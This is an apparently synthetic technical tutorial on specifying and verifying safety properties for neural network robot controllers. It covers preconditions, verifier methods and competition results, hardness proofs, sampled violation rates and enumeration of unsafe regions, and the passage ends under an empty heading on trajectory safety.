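# Specifying and checking safety properties for neural network controllers

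## What a safety property for a learned controller says

A neural network controller reads sensor values at regular intervals and chooses an action each time, such as a robot's next movement. A safety property for such a controller states that it must not choose a given action for any input in a given region. For example, a robot must not drive forward when a wall is directly ahead. An engineer defines both the region and the forbidden action in numbers, so a program can check the property against the network itself and, in favourable cases, prove that it holds for every input in the region.

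The running example is a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without a map. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) use it to explain what a property is in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At every step the robot receives seven numbers, which make up the state. Five are laser readings, $x_0, \dots, x_4$, which give the distance to the nearest obstacle in five directions on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two, $x_5$ and $x_6$, give the distance and heading of the goal on a scale from −1 to 1. The robot has three actions (forward, left, right), and the network has one output for each, $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The robot carries out the action with the highest output. The network together with this rule is the controller, also called a policy.

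No engineer writes down which action belongs to which state. The controller acquires that mapping through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that usually takes place in a simulator. After each action the simulator returns the next state and a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

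where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a robot much like this one, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, set the reward to 1 when the robot reaches the goal. At every other step it is the distance the robot has gained on the goal, minus a small constant that favours short paths. Their simulator also returns a cost signal, a second number that is positive when an unsafe event such as a collision has occurred. A training algorithm can subtract the cost from the reward, keep it under a threshold or ignore it.

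### Why a high average reward is not enough

The usual test of a trained controller is to run it for many episodes (attempts at the task) and average the rewards. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, checked how much this average reveals about safety. They used CartPole, a benchmark in which the controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. The controller earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the reward directly measures how long it avoids failure. They took six controllers with near-maximal average reward and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps from every permitted starting state. All six proofs failed. The proof method overestimates where the cart can go, so a failed proof does not by itself show that a controller is unsafe, but for two of the six they found real starting states that lead to failure before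 step 200.

For one of those two, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to failure. A test of 1,000 random episodes would have about a 0.012% chance of including such a state. The controllers in this experiment were decision trees, but averaging over episodes can hide rare failures in neural networks in the same way. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) had already argued that standard evaluation finds rare catastrophic failures very inefficiently and can create a false sense of safety.

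In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues give evidence for neural networks on nearly the same robot, with seven lasers instead of five. They trained 780 controllers, all with a success rate of at least 96% during training. Then they used a verifier, a program that either proves a property or returns a state that breaks it, to look for states in which the robot drives forward into a close obstacle although it has room to turn. They checked obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. 752 of the 780 controllers failed for at least one of these positions.

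Amir and colleagues counted a failure only when the output for "forward" beat the others by a set margin, so near-ties between outputs do not explain this figure. The margin was larger than three quarters of the gaps between highest and second-highest output that they had sampled from ordinary episodes. A controller fails if the region contains even one bad state, so the figure is not a collision rate. But it does mean that the engineers could learn almost nothing from a 96% success rate about which controllers had the flaw.

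### Precondition and postcondition

A safety property has two parts. The precondition is the region $X$ of states to which the property applies, and the postcondition is what the property demands of the controller's output there. If $k$ is the forbidden action, the property reads

$$x \in X \implies y_k < \max_{i \neq k} y_i .$$

The right-hand side means that at least one other action has a higher output than action $k$, so the robot will not carry out $k$. For the five-laser robot, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli forbid "forward" in the following region:

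| Input | Meaning | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | front laser | [0, 0.05] |
| $x_1, x_3$ | lasers on either side of the front one | [0.03, 0.08] |
| $x_0, x_4$ | outermost lasers | [0.95, 1] |
| $x_5, x_6$ | distance and heading of the goal | [−1, 1] |

In other words, the robot has a broad obstacle right in front of it and open space on both sides. The bound is 0.05 because Marchesini and colleagues measured that the robot needs at least this distance, on the normalised scale, to turn at full speed without hitting what is in front. The two goal values span their whole range, so the property applies even when the goal lies straight behind the obstacle, where a reward for getting closer to the goal favours driving on.

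A precondition with one interval per input is a box, here in seven dimensions. Each of the five laser intervals covers a twentieth of its scale, so the box takes up $0.05^5$ of the space of possible states, or one part in 3.2 million. Uniform random samples would therefore rarely land in the region that matters. A robot in a real arena meets walls far more often than this fraction suggests, because its states are not uniformly random.

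Suppose now that the robot is in the state

$$s = (0.97,\ 0.05,\ 0.02,\ 0.06,\ 0.98,\ 0.4,\ 0.1)$$

and the network's outputs are 1.2 for forward, 0.7 for left and 2.1 for right. All seven values lie in their intervals, so the property applies. The robot turns right, and the property holds at $s$. In a second state,

$$s' = (0.96,\ 0.07,\ 0.04,\ 0.05,\ 0.99,\ 0.4,\ 0),$$

the outputs are 2.3, 1.9 and 0.8. The property applies again, but this time the robot drives forward. The state $s'$ is a counterexample, a state in the precondition where the controller breaks the property. If the front reading in $s'$ were 0.3, the state would lie outside the box and the property would place no demand on the controller at all.

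The controller satisfies the property only if it avoids "forward" at every state in the box. Its violation rate is the share of the box's volume where it chooses "forward". Both concern single decisions, so satisfying the property doesn't guarantee that a sequence of permitted decisions keeps the robot safe.

The notation for postconditions in the literature can be misread in two ways. First, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli print the postcondition as $y_0 < y_1, y_2$, which taken literally requires "forward" to have the lowest output of the three. The state $s$ would then count as a violation, because 1.2 is more than 0.7, although the robot turns right and hits nothing. However, they explain that the controller should never select the action, and the algorithm of Marchesini and colleagues counts a violation only when no other output exceeds the forbidden one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini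 (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the postcondition for the same kind of robot as $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, which fits what the robot does. Second, Amir and colleagues use "postcondition" for the negation of the desired behaviour ($y_0 > y_1$ and $y_0 > y_2$), because their verifier searches for a state that fulfils it, so a solution means that the controller has failed.

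How wide to make the box is a matter of judgement. Marchesini and colleagues' 11-laser version restricts only the front reading to a narrow interval and lets the other ten take any value, so the property also covers a robot with obstacles on all sides. Amir and colleagues require every laser except the one facing the obstacle to read at least 0.2, which leaves enough room to turn, so a controller cannot violate their property in a situation with no way out. The five-laser box is narrower than either because it describes only one shape of obstacle. A thin pole in front of the robot, with a reading of 0.6 on each side, falls outside this box and needs a separate property.

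### Rewards and cost signals

Even a good reward does not make safety properties unnecessary, because a controller can make up for reward lost in one place with reward gained in another. Marchesini and colleagues trained robots in arenas where an obstacle triggers the cost signal but does not stop the robot, so a path through it can increase the total reward. In a test arena with the same kind of obstacles, controllers trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached the most goals when training included no penalty for collisions, 10.0 on average, but also had by far the highest average cost, 52.0. With a penalty based on safety properties, they averaged 7.7 goals and a cost of 17.9.

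Penalizing collisions in the reward helps, but it does not guarantee safety. Amir and colleagues' robots lost one point for each collision, as much as they gained by reaching the target, and 752 of the 780 still had the flaw. In CartPole, the reward covered safety completely.

A safety property forbids an action but does not require progress towards a goal, so a robot that turns on the spot forever satisfies the five-laser property. Amir and colleagues therefore added three properties to check for endless turning, and only two of their 780 controllers satisfied all six. One would advance towards an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres away, while the other would not if the obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres. Both are safe by the six properties, but the second will take longer routes and may never reach a goal close to a wall. Training still has to rely on the reward to get the robot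 to its goal.

The cost signal is closer in purpose to a safety property, since it concerns the same collisions, but it marks only states that the robot has already visited. A robot that hits a wall with the goal to its left receives a positive cost for that one state and action. Marchesini and colleagues point out that the signal carries no information about neighbouring states where the same action would be just as risky. The network may or may not generalise to those states, and the robot has to collide several more times before the training algorithm has enough examples.

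*Trial without Error* (2017) concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning agents learn to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it, so they cannot learn a task with zero catastrophes. In its experiments, an agent kept causing catastrophes even though it received large negative rewards for them. This was probably due to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things.

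A property covers every state in its box, including states the controller never visits, and it does not weaken as training goes on. But someone has to specify the box correctly. If the engineer misjudges the robot's turning distance, the property will be wrong too, whereas a simulator registers collisions regardless of the engineer's estimate.

### Safety and robustness

A network is robust at an input $c$ if it makes the same choice for every input within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of $c$. Terminology varies. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines a safety property as any statement that inputs from one region lead to outputs in another, and calls robustness perhaps the most famous example. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) puts properties that depend on what the inputs mean in a separate category, domain-specific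 properties. Its example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller that reads five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruder, and issues one of five advisories. The robot's property also belongs in this category, because the number 0.05 makes sense only because $x_2$ is the distance to an obstacle.

Robustness only requires the controller to choose the same action near $c$ as it does at $c$, so a robust controller can still be unsafe. If the robot drives forward at $s'$ and at every state near it, it hits the wall every time, even though the controller is robust there. A safe controller also need not be robust. One that turns left in one half of the box and right in the other never breaks the safety property, but it is not robust along the border between the halves. The regions usually differ too, since a robustness check covers a small neighbourhood of one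 state, while the robot's box includes every possible position of the goal.

Safety and robustness can coincide when the precondition is itself a neighbourhood of $s$, for instance all readings within sensor noise of $s$. Marzari and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that a proof of safety may then be equivalent to a proof of robustness. Robustness implies safety if the controller's choice at $s$ is safe, because it then makes the same safe choice throughout the neighbourhood. Safety is guaranteed to imply robustness only when there are two actions, because with three the robot can switch between the two safe ones, such as right and left, without breaking the property. If the choice at $s$ is safe, the safety property is exactly equivalent to a weaker form of robustness, which requires only that no small change of input switches the choice to the forbidden action.

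*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu's input space. In 125 of them, the network was proved safe against a switch to any wrong advisory, and in the other 52 the proof covered only specific wrong advisories. Someone who wants robustness would count those 52 as partial results, but a proof that rules out one particular wrong advisory is enough for an engineer who is worried only about that advisory.

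### From one property to a set

The five-laser property covers one shape of obstacle and one action, so a useful safety specification needs many properties. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) counts producing them among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field. According to Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, earlier work on training with properties used three to five that engineers had written by hand, and the robots ran into unsafe situations that none of the properties covered. Data and the controller's own failures are the obvious other sources, but a program that turns every collision into a new box soon produces hundreds that overlap or nearly repeat one another. The remaining questions are how to keep the set small and consistent without losing the cases that matter, and whether to use it only to check a finished controller or also to train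 it, repair it and supervise it while it runs.

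## Proving a property, finding a counterexample and measuring violations

Testing a neural network controller on sample states can reveal that it violates a property but cannot rule out a violation, because even a small box of states contains far more than anyone could try. A verifier can rule out violations across the whole box because it analyzes the network's equations rather than individual states.

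The first step is to turn the property into a question about a single number. For the robot this is the safety margin

$$F(x) = \max(y_1, y_2) - y_0,$$

the amount by which the better of the two permitted actions beats "forward". At the state $s$ from the previous section the margin is 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9, and at the counterexample $s'$ it is 1.9 − 2.3 = −0.4. The controller satisfies the property exactly when $F(x) > 0$ for every state in the box. Verifiers usually attach the calculation of $F$ to the network as an extra layer, so that they only have to examine one output.

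### Searching for a violating state

Most controllers in this literature consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, so it is either active and outputs $z$, or inactive and outputs 0. Once a solver has fixed which units are active, the whole network is a linear function. The solver can then use linear programming, which is fast, to find a state in the box with $F(x) \le 0$ or show that none exists for that combination of active units. If none exists for any combination, the property holds.

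The difficulty is the number of combinations of active and inactive units. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) used navigation controllers with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units each. Such a network is tiny by current standards, but its 128 hidden units have $2^{128}$ combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. A solver can skip most of them. For instance, if a unit's sum is positive for every state in the box, the unit is never inactive. But in the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

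The input to such a search is short. In VNN-LIB, the standard file format for these problems, the five-laser property consists of two inequalities for each of the network's seven inputs and two for its outputs, $y_0 \ge y_1$ and $y_0 \ge y_2$. The output inequalities describe a counterexample, as in Amir and colleagues' notation. The survey by Marzari and colleagues recommends this kind of search for debugging because it yields a concrete state an engineer can examine.

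### Bounding the outputs and splitting the box

The alternative to searching is to calculate bounds on the margin that hold everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above zero, the property holds for every state in the box.

A network with one input is enough to show how this works. Suppose its safety margin is

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 0.2 \quad \text{for } x \in [0, 1].$$

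Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries an interval through the network one operation at a time:

- $x$ lies in [0, 1], so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in [0, 1].
- $x - 0.5$ lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ lies in [0, 0.5].
- The smallest conceivable margin is $0 - 0.5 + 0.2 = -0.3$ and the largest is $1 - 0 + 0.2 = 1.2$.

The result, [−0.3, 1.2], contains both positive and negative numbers, so it does not show whether the property holds. The true range is [0.2, 0.7], since $F$ rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in the first half of the interval and stays at 0.7 in the second. The bounds are loose because the method does not account for both terms depending on the same $x$. A margin of −0.3 would require $x = 0$ in the first term and $x = 1$ in the second.

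Splitting the interval at 0.5 solves the problem. In the left half, $x - 0.5$ is never positive, so the second term is 0 and the margin lies in [0.2, 0.7]. In the right half, the first term lies in [0.5, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so the margin lies in [0.2, 1.2]. The upper bound on the right is still too high, but the proof needs only the lower bound. That bound is 0.2 in both halves, so the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere.

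Linear bounds remember more about where a value came from. If a unit's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then its output never exceeds the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

In the example, $z = x - 0.5$ with $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, so the line is $0.5x$. The first term is exactly $x$ on [0, 1]. Therefore

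$$F(x) \ge x - 0.5x + 0.2 = 0.5x + 0.2 \ge 0.2,$$

and the proof succeeds without a split. In a real network the verifier repeats this for every unit and ends up with a bound of the form $F(x) \ge a^\top x + b$. The minimum of that expression over a box is easy to calculate. Each input takes its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest value if it is negative. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this and splits the box whenever the bound is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

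The bounds get looser from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Interval propagation puts the output between −56 and 32, but the exact range is −33 to 18.89. To reach −56, the first unit of the second hidden layer would have to output 28 while the other outputs 0, and no input produces that combination.

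A verifier can split an input interval in half, or it can pick one unit and treat its active and inactive cases separately, which removes the approximation at that unit. Splitting inputs works well when there are few inputs. Halving all seven of the robot's intervals once gives 128 pieces, and halving them all four times gives 268 million, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully and discard pieces as soon as it has decided them. Splitting units brings back the previous method's combinations of active and inactive cases, but the bounds settle many of them together.

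If the upper bound is below zero, the controller picks the forbidden action everywhere in the piece. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation in this setting by that condition, but this is too strict because a single bad state breaks the property. A verifier therefore also runs the network on individual states from the undecided pieces and stops at the first counterexample.

### Why no verifier is always fast

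The problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every instance quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause has a form like "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$".

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems that turns such formulas into ReLU networks, and the idea behind it also explains the hardness. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause above fails only if $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and $r = 0$, and one unit can detect this:

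$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - p - (1 - q) - r\big)$$

is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of these units over all clauses is 0 exactly when the formula is satisfied. An input of 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so a second output adds up $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all inputs. This expression is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between.

If we define a counterexample as a state for which both sums are 0, the network has a counterexample if and only if the formula has a solution. The network is only slightly larger than the formula, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on 3-SAT. This is a worst-case result. Trained networks do not normally encode 3-SAT formulas, so many real instances are much easier, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

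### What current verifiers handle

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose seventh edition the organisers scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon. In 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, seven verifiers competed on 16 regular sets of problems. Every instance had a time limit, and all instances of a set together could take at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The results for the regular sets were as follows:

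| Verifier | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 747 | 354 | 0 |

Some of these differences arise because nnenum entered only 11 of the 16 sets and SobolBox only 9. The overall scores compare each verifier with the best one on each set, so a top score does not mean that a verifier solved nearly everything. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on the same approach, which combines linear bounds and splitting on a graphics processor.

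Controllers are among the smaller networks in the competition. ACAS Xu, the aircraft controller from the previous section, has 300 units. Its 186 instances originally took from seconds to days to check, and some never finished. In 2025 the competition limited each one to 116 seconds. Another set covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and its properties must hold over the entire bounded state space instead of a small region. The robot's navigation controllers, with two layers of 64 units, have about 6,000 weights, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network, so they are well within the size range these tools were built for.

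A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark set uses an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its instances change only a single pixel. Another uses vision transformers, a common type of image network, shrunk to about 70,000 weights because larger ones would have been too hard. A robot that steers by camera is therefore much harder to verify than one that steers by laser.

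The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares verifiers on ACAS Xu and on controllers for CartPole, a lunar lander and an aircraft that has to rejoin a formation. Many tools take about the same time on ACAS Xu, but on the other controllers, bound-based methods increasingly outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows. This matters for large sets of properties, which require hundreds of verifier runs. All the networks were fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed list of actions. The properties allowed for sensor noise around a state, so their regions were smaller than the robot's box, which leaves the goal unrestricted.

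Even a proof depends on the program that produced it and on computer arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that break a property on one machine but not on another, because the outputs are almost tied and the machines round differently. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, the number of correct proofs by SobolBox fell from 1,122 to 740. SobolBox samples states, improves the worst ones by local search and reports "safe" if it finds no counterexample, without calculating bounds. Its developer describes this method as unsound. An engineer can protect the robot against near-ties by requiring a margin above 0, such as 0.001.

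Sampling can also help a verifier that does calculate bounds. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, runs the network on random states, records the lowest and highest sum at each hidden unit, and uses these narrower intervals to draw the straight lines, which makes the final bounds much tighter. On image classifiers, it certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers did, and it gave answers for competition instances that those verifiers had left open. But the intervals may be slightly too narrow, so the result holds with a confidence of at least 99% instead of certainty. An engineer should therefore record such results separately from proofs.

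### The violation rate

A yes-or-no answer treats a controller with one bad state like a controller that always drives into the wall. Most controllers fail at least some of their properties, as Amir and colleagues' did, so an engineer who wants to compare them needs a number. In symbols, the violation rate on a box $X$ is

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in X : F(x) \le 0\}}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}.$$

A verifier can calculate the violation rate exactly. It checks whether the box contains both safe and violating states. If so, it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half. When every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, it adds up the volumes of the unsafe ones. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, the input box is a unit square. The safe part consists of the right half and a 0.24 by 0.49 rectangle in the lower left corner. Its area is about 0.618, so the violation rate is about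 38%.

Each question in this procedure is an NP-hard problem, and there can be a great many pieces. Marzari and colleagues needed 234 minutes to compute the exact count for a network with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units.

Counting counterexamples is harder than finding one because the counterexamples of the 3-SAT network correspond one to one to the solutions of the formula. Counting them is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Computing the violation rate, which measures volume instead of single points, is also #P-hard. To show this, we drop the second output and pass each input through a steep ramp that is 0 below one half and 1 above it. With $v$ variables, each solution then fills a small box that takes up $1/2^v$ of the volume, apart from thin slices at the ramps. If the ramps are steep enough, multiplying the violation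 rate by $2^v$ and rounding gives the number of solutions.

Guaranteeing an estimate of the violation rate to within a fixed factor is at least as hard as deciding whether a counterexample exists, because the estimate must be 0 when the rate is 0 and positive otherwise. An estimate that only has to be within a fixed number of percentage points of the true rate, with high probability, can be fast to compute.

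### Estimating the rate from samples

To get such an answer, a program draws $m$ states uniformly at random from the box, runs the network on each and counts how often it chooses the forbidden action. Let $\hat p$ be the share of violations among the samples. Each sample either violates the property or does not, and the samples are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

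For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $t$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1.84}{m}}.$$

With 10,000 samples, the error is at most about 1.4 percentage points, and with 100 samples, about 14. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. This bound does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so it is the same for a robot with seven inputs as for one with 700, whereas the number of pieces in an exact count can become enormous.

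If none of the samples violates the property, a better bound is available. A controller with violation rate $p$ passes all $m$ tests with probability $(1-p)^m$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m},$$

so zero violations in 10,000 samples mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 0.03%. That is a strong result for so little work, but it is far from a proof. A flaw as rare as the one in König and colleagues' CartPole controller would almost certainly escape 10,000 samples.

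Marchesini and colleagues compared sampled estimates of violation rates with exact calculations. They needed a fast estimate because they recompute the rate throughout training and use it as a penalty. They saved ten controllers at random points during training and calculated their violation rates for three properties, which forbid driving or turning towards a close obstacle in front, on the left and on the right. They calculated the exact rates with ProVe, a verifier by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli.

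| Method | Mean violation rate | Relative error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 76.53% | – | about 157 s |
| 100 samples | 76.00% | 0.69% | 0.053 s |
| 1,000 samples | 76.13% | 0.52% | 0.056 s |
| 10,000 samples | 76.17% | 0.47% | 0.060 s |

Sampling was about 2,600 times as fast, and 10,000 samples took hardly longer than 100 because the hardware processes them in parallel. The small errors, however, are for an average over 30 estimates, in which the deviations partly cancel. A single estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points at a rate like this, so the error for one controller and one property will typically be much larger than 0.69%.

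In the last row, the average estimate is 0.36 points below the exact value, although with 10,000 samples per estimate, chance should move the average by less than 0.1 points. The estimate is also too low for all three properties, so a small systematic difference between the methods seems more likely than chance, perhaps in how ProVe treats pieces that are too small to split further. A gap of this size does not matter for a training penalty.

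A more serious limitation is that the controllers were still learning and violated the properties in about three quarters of the box. Sampling has a smaller relative error when violations are this common. If a finished controller violates a property in only 0.1% of the box, 100 samples will contain no violation about nine times out of ten, and the estimate will then be 0, a relative error of 100%. An engineer therefore needs more samples as the controller improves, and a proof becomes more worth trying.

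### Listing the unsafe regions

The violation rate measures how much of the box is unsafe, but not where the unsafe regions are. An engineer needs the regions themselves to retrain the controller on its failures or to list the states in which a shield should step in. Listing the regions exactly also gives their volume, so it is at least as hard as counting.

Exact enumeration, which the survey by Marzari and colleagues traces to Matoba and Fleuret (2020), computes the unsafe set as a union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. The sides are flat because the network is linear wherever the same units are active. For larger networks, the union contains too many polytopes for the program to hold in memory or for people to interpret.

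PREMAP splits the box into pieces and uses linear bounds on each piece to find a region that is certainly unsafe. The reasoning is the same as in the proof for the one-input example, with the sign reversed. If an upper bound $a^\top x + b$ on the margin is below zero in some part of a piece, every state in that part is a counterexample. PREMAP may miss unsafe states, but it never reports a safe state as unsafe.

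ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the bounds with samples. It draws 3,500 random states from a box. If all of them are safe, it files the box as safe, and if all of them violate the property, it files it as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and continues until the pieces reach a minimum width ε.

The number 3,500 follows from the same calculation as the bound for zero violations. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the probability that all 3,500 samples are safe is less than $0.995^{3500}$, or about 1 in 40 million. For a list of 10,000 boxes, the chance that this happens to any of them is about 0.02%. So with very high confidence, at least 99.5% of each box on the list of safe regions is safe. The list is not a proof, because the remaining 0.5% of a box can still contain a counterexample.

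Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds at least a fraction $\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$ of the safe region if the region consists of boxes at least $k$ times as wide as ε in each of $d$ dimensions. The fraction is below one because the method may lose up to one cell of width ε at each end of a box in each dimension. The guaranteed fraction falls quickly as inputs are added. With $k = 20$, it is 81% for two inputs and 48% for the robot's seven.

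The method did far better than that in practice. For the small network whose exact count took 234 minutes, it took 0.4 seconds and found a safe share of 78.5%, compared with the true 79.1%. For a navigation controller with 22 inputs, it took about a minute, listed 545 safe boxes and found a safe share of 64.7%, compared with a true share of 67.6% estimated from a million random samples. For another navigation controller, it classified the whole box as safe, and a conventional verifier confirmed this.

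RF-ProVe, a more recent method, uses randomised decision trees to propose regions, then refines them by sampling from them again. The following comparison, from the survey by Marzari and colleagues, reports each method's coverage, which is the share of the target region it found, and its error, which is how much of its answer is wrong.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
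| Vertical collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
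| Formation flight | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Giving up certainty saves a lot of time. RF-ProVe's advantage is clearest in formation flight, where it found more of the region than PREMAP in a tenth of the time. On CartPole and the lunar lander, however, the older ε-ProVe was faster. These figures come from the paper that introduced RF-ProVe, so an independent comparison would be useful. Many of the coverage figures are just above 75% or 90%, which suggests that the programs stopped when they reached a target and could have found more of the region with more time.

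For most uses, coverage matters more than error. A method with 76% coverage and an error of 0.3% is almost always right about the states it lists, but it leaves out about a quarter of the region. That is good enough for choosing states to retrain on, but not for a component that blocks "forward" only in the listed regions, because the robot would still drive into the wall from the states the method missed. That component needs an outer bound, which is a list that contains every unsafe state, even if it also includes some safe ones. The survey mentions a method by Kotha and colleagues that computes outer bounds but does not scale well to large controllers.

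### What uniform sampling ignores

The violation rate weights every part of the box equally, but the robot does not spend equal time in each. Suppose that all the violations lie in one twentieth of the box, where the goal is almost straight behind the obstacle, and that the controller drives forward in 40% of the states there. The violation rate is then 2%, however often the robot visits that part. If the robot usually approaches walls because the goal is behind them, 90% of its visits to the box may fall in this part, and if those visits are spread evenly within it, the robot drives at the wall in 36% of all visits. If only one visit in a thousand falls there, the figure is 0.04%.

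If no part of the box receives more than $c$ times the visits it would receive under uniform sampling, then the share of visits with a violation is at most $c$ times the violation rate. In the example, the robot makes 90% of its visits in 5% of the volume, so $c$ is 18, and 18 times 2% gives the 36% above. With $c = 100$, the bound of 0.03% from 10,000 clean samples means that violations could still occur in up to 3% of visits.

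Uniform samples also include states that cannot occur. The front-obstacle property of Marchesini and colleagues leaves ten of the 11 lasers unrestricted. If a program draws these ten readings independently, both neighbours of the front laser read less than 0.1 in only 1% of the samples, whereas in front of a wall they would almost always do so. Most samples describe a jagged scene, with near and far readings mixed at random, unlike anything in most arenas. The rates of about 76% from the comparison above are accurate for the box but may be a poor guide to how those controllers behaved in front of real walls.

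The rate also depends on the choice of box. If an engineer extends the interval for the front laser from [0, 0.05] to [0, 0.5] and the controller never drives forward in the added part, the rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, even though the controller hasn't changed. Rates can therefore be meaningfully compared between two controllers on the same property, but not between two properties with different boxes for the same controller.

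One remedy is to sample from the states the robot actually visits. This better predicts how often the controller will violate the property in this arena, but it can miss rare states, just as average reward does. The estimate also goes out of date. Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey that a controller shapes the states it encounters, so retraining changes both the visits and the violations, and a new arena changes them again. A uniform sample has neither problem because it depends only on the network and the box. An engineer can report both estimates and look more closely at any property where they differ widely.

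A proof that no state in the box violates the property holds regardless of which states the robot visits or how often. It remains valid in a new arena as long as the network stays the same.

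## Why safe single decisions do not add up to a safe trajectory

A verifier can prove that the robot never chooses "forward" in the five-laser box, but that proof covers one decision at a time. Whether the robot ever hits a wall depends on its trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that results when controller and environment act on each other. The survey by Marzari and colleagues gives the corresponding property for a navigating robot. For a set $X_0$ of starting states and a set $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ of collision states, it requires

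$$\forall s_0 \in X_0,\ \forall t \ge 0: \quad s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} .$$

A verifier can check the five-laser property using only the network, because the property doesn't involve a next state. The trajectory property also depends on where each action takes the robot.

### Mistakes that come before the danger

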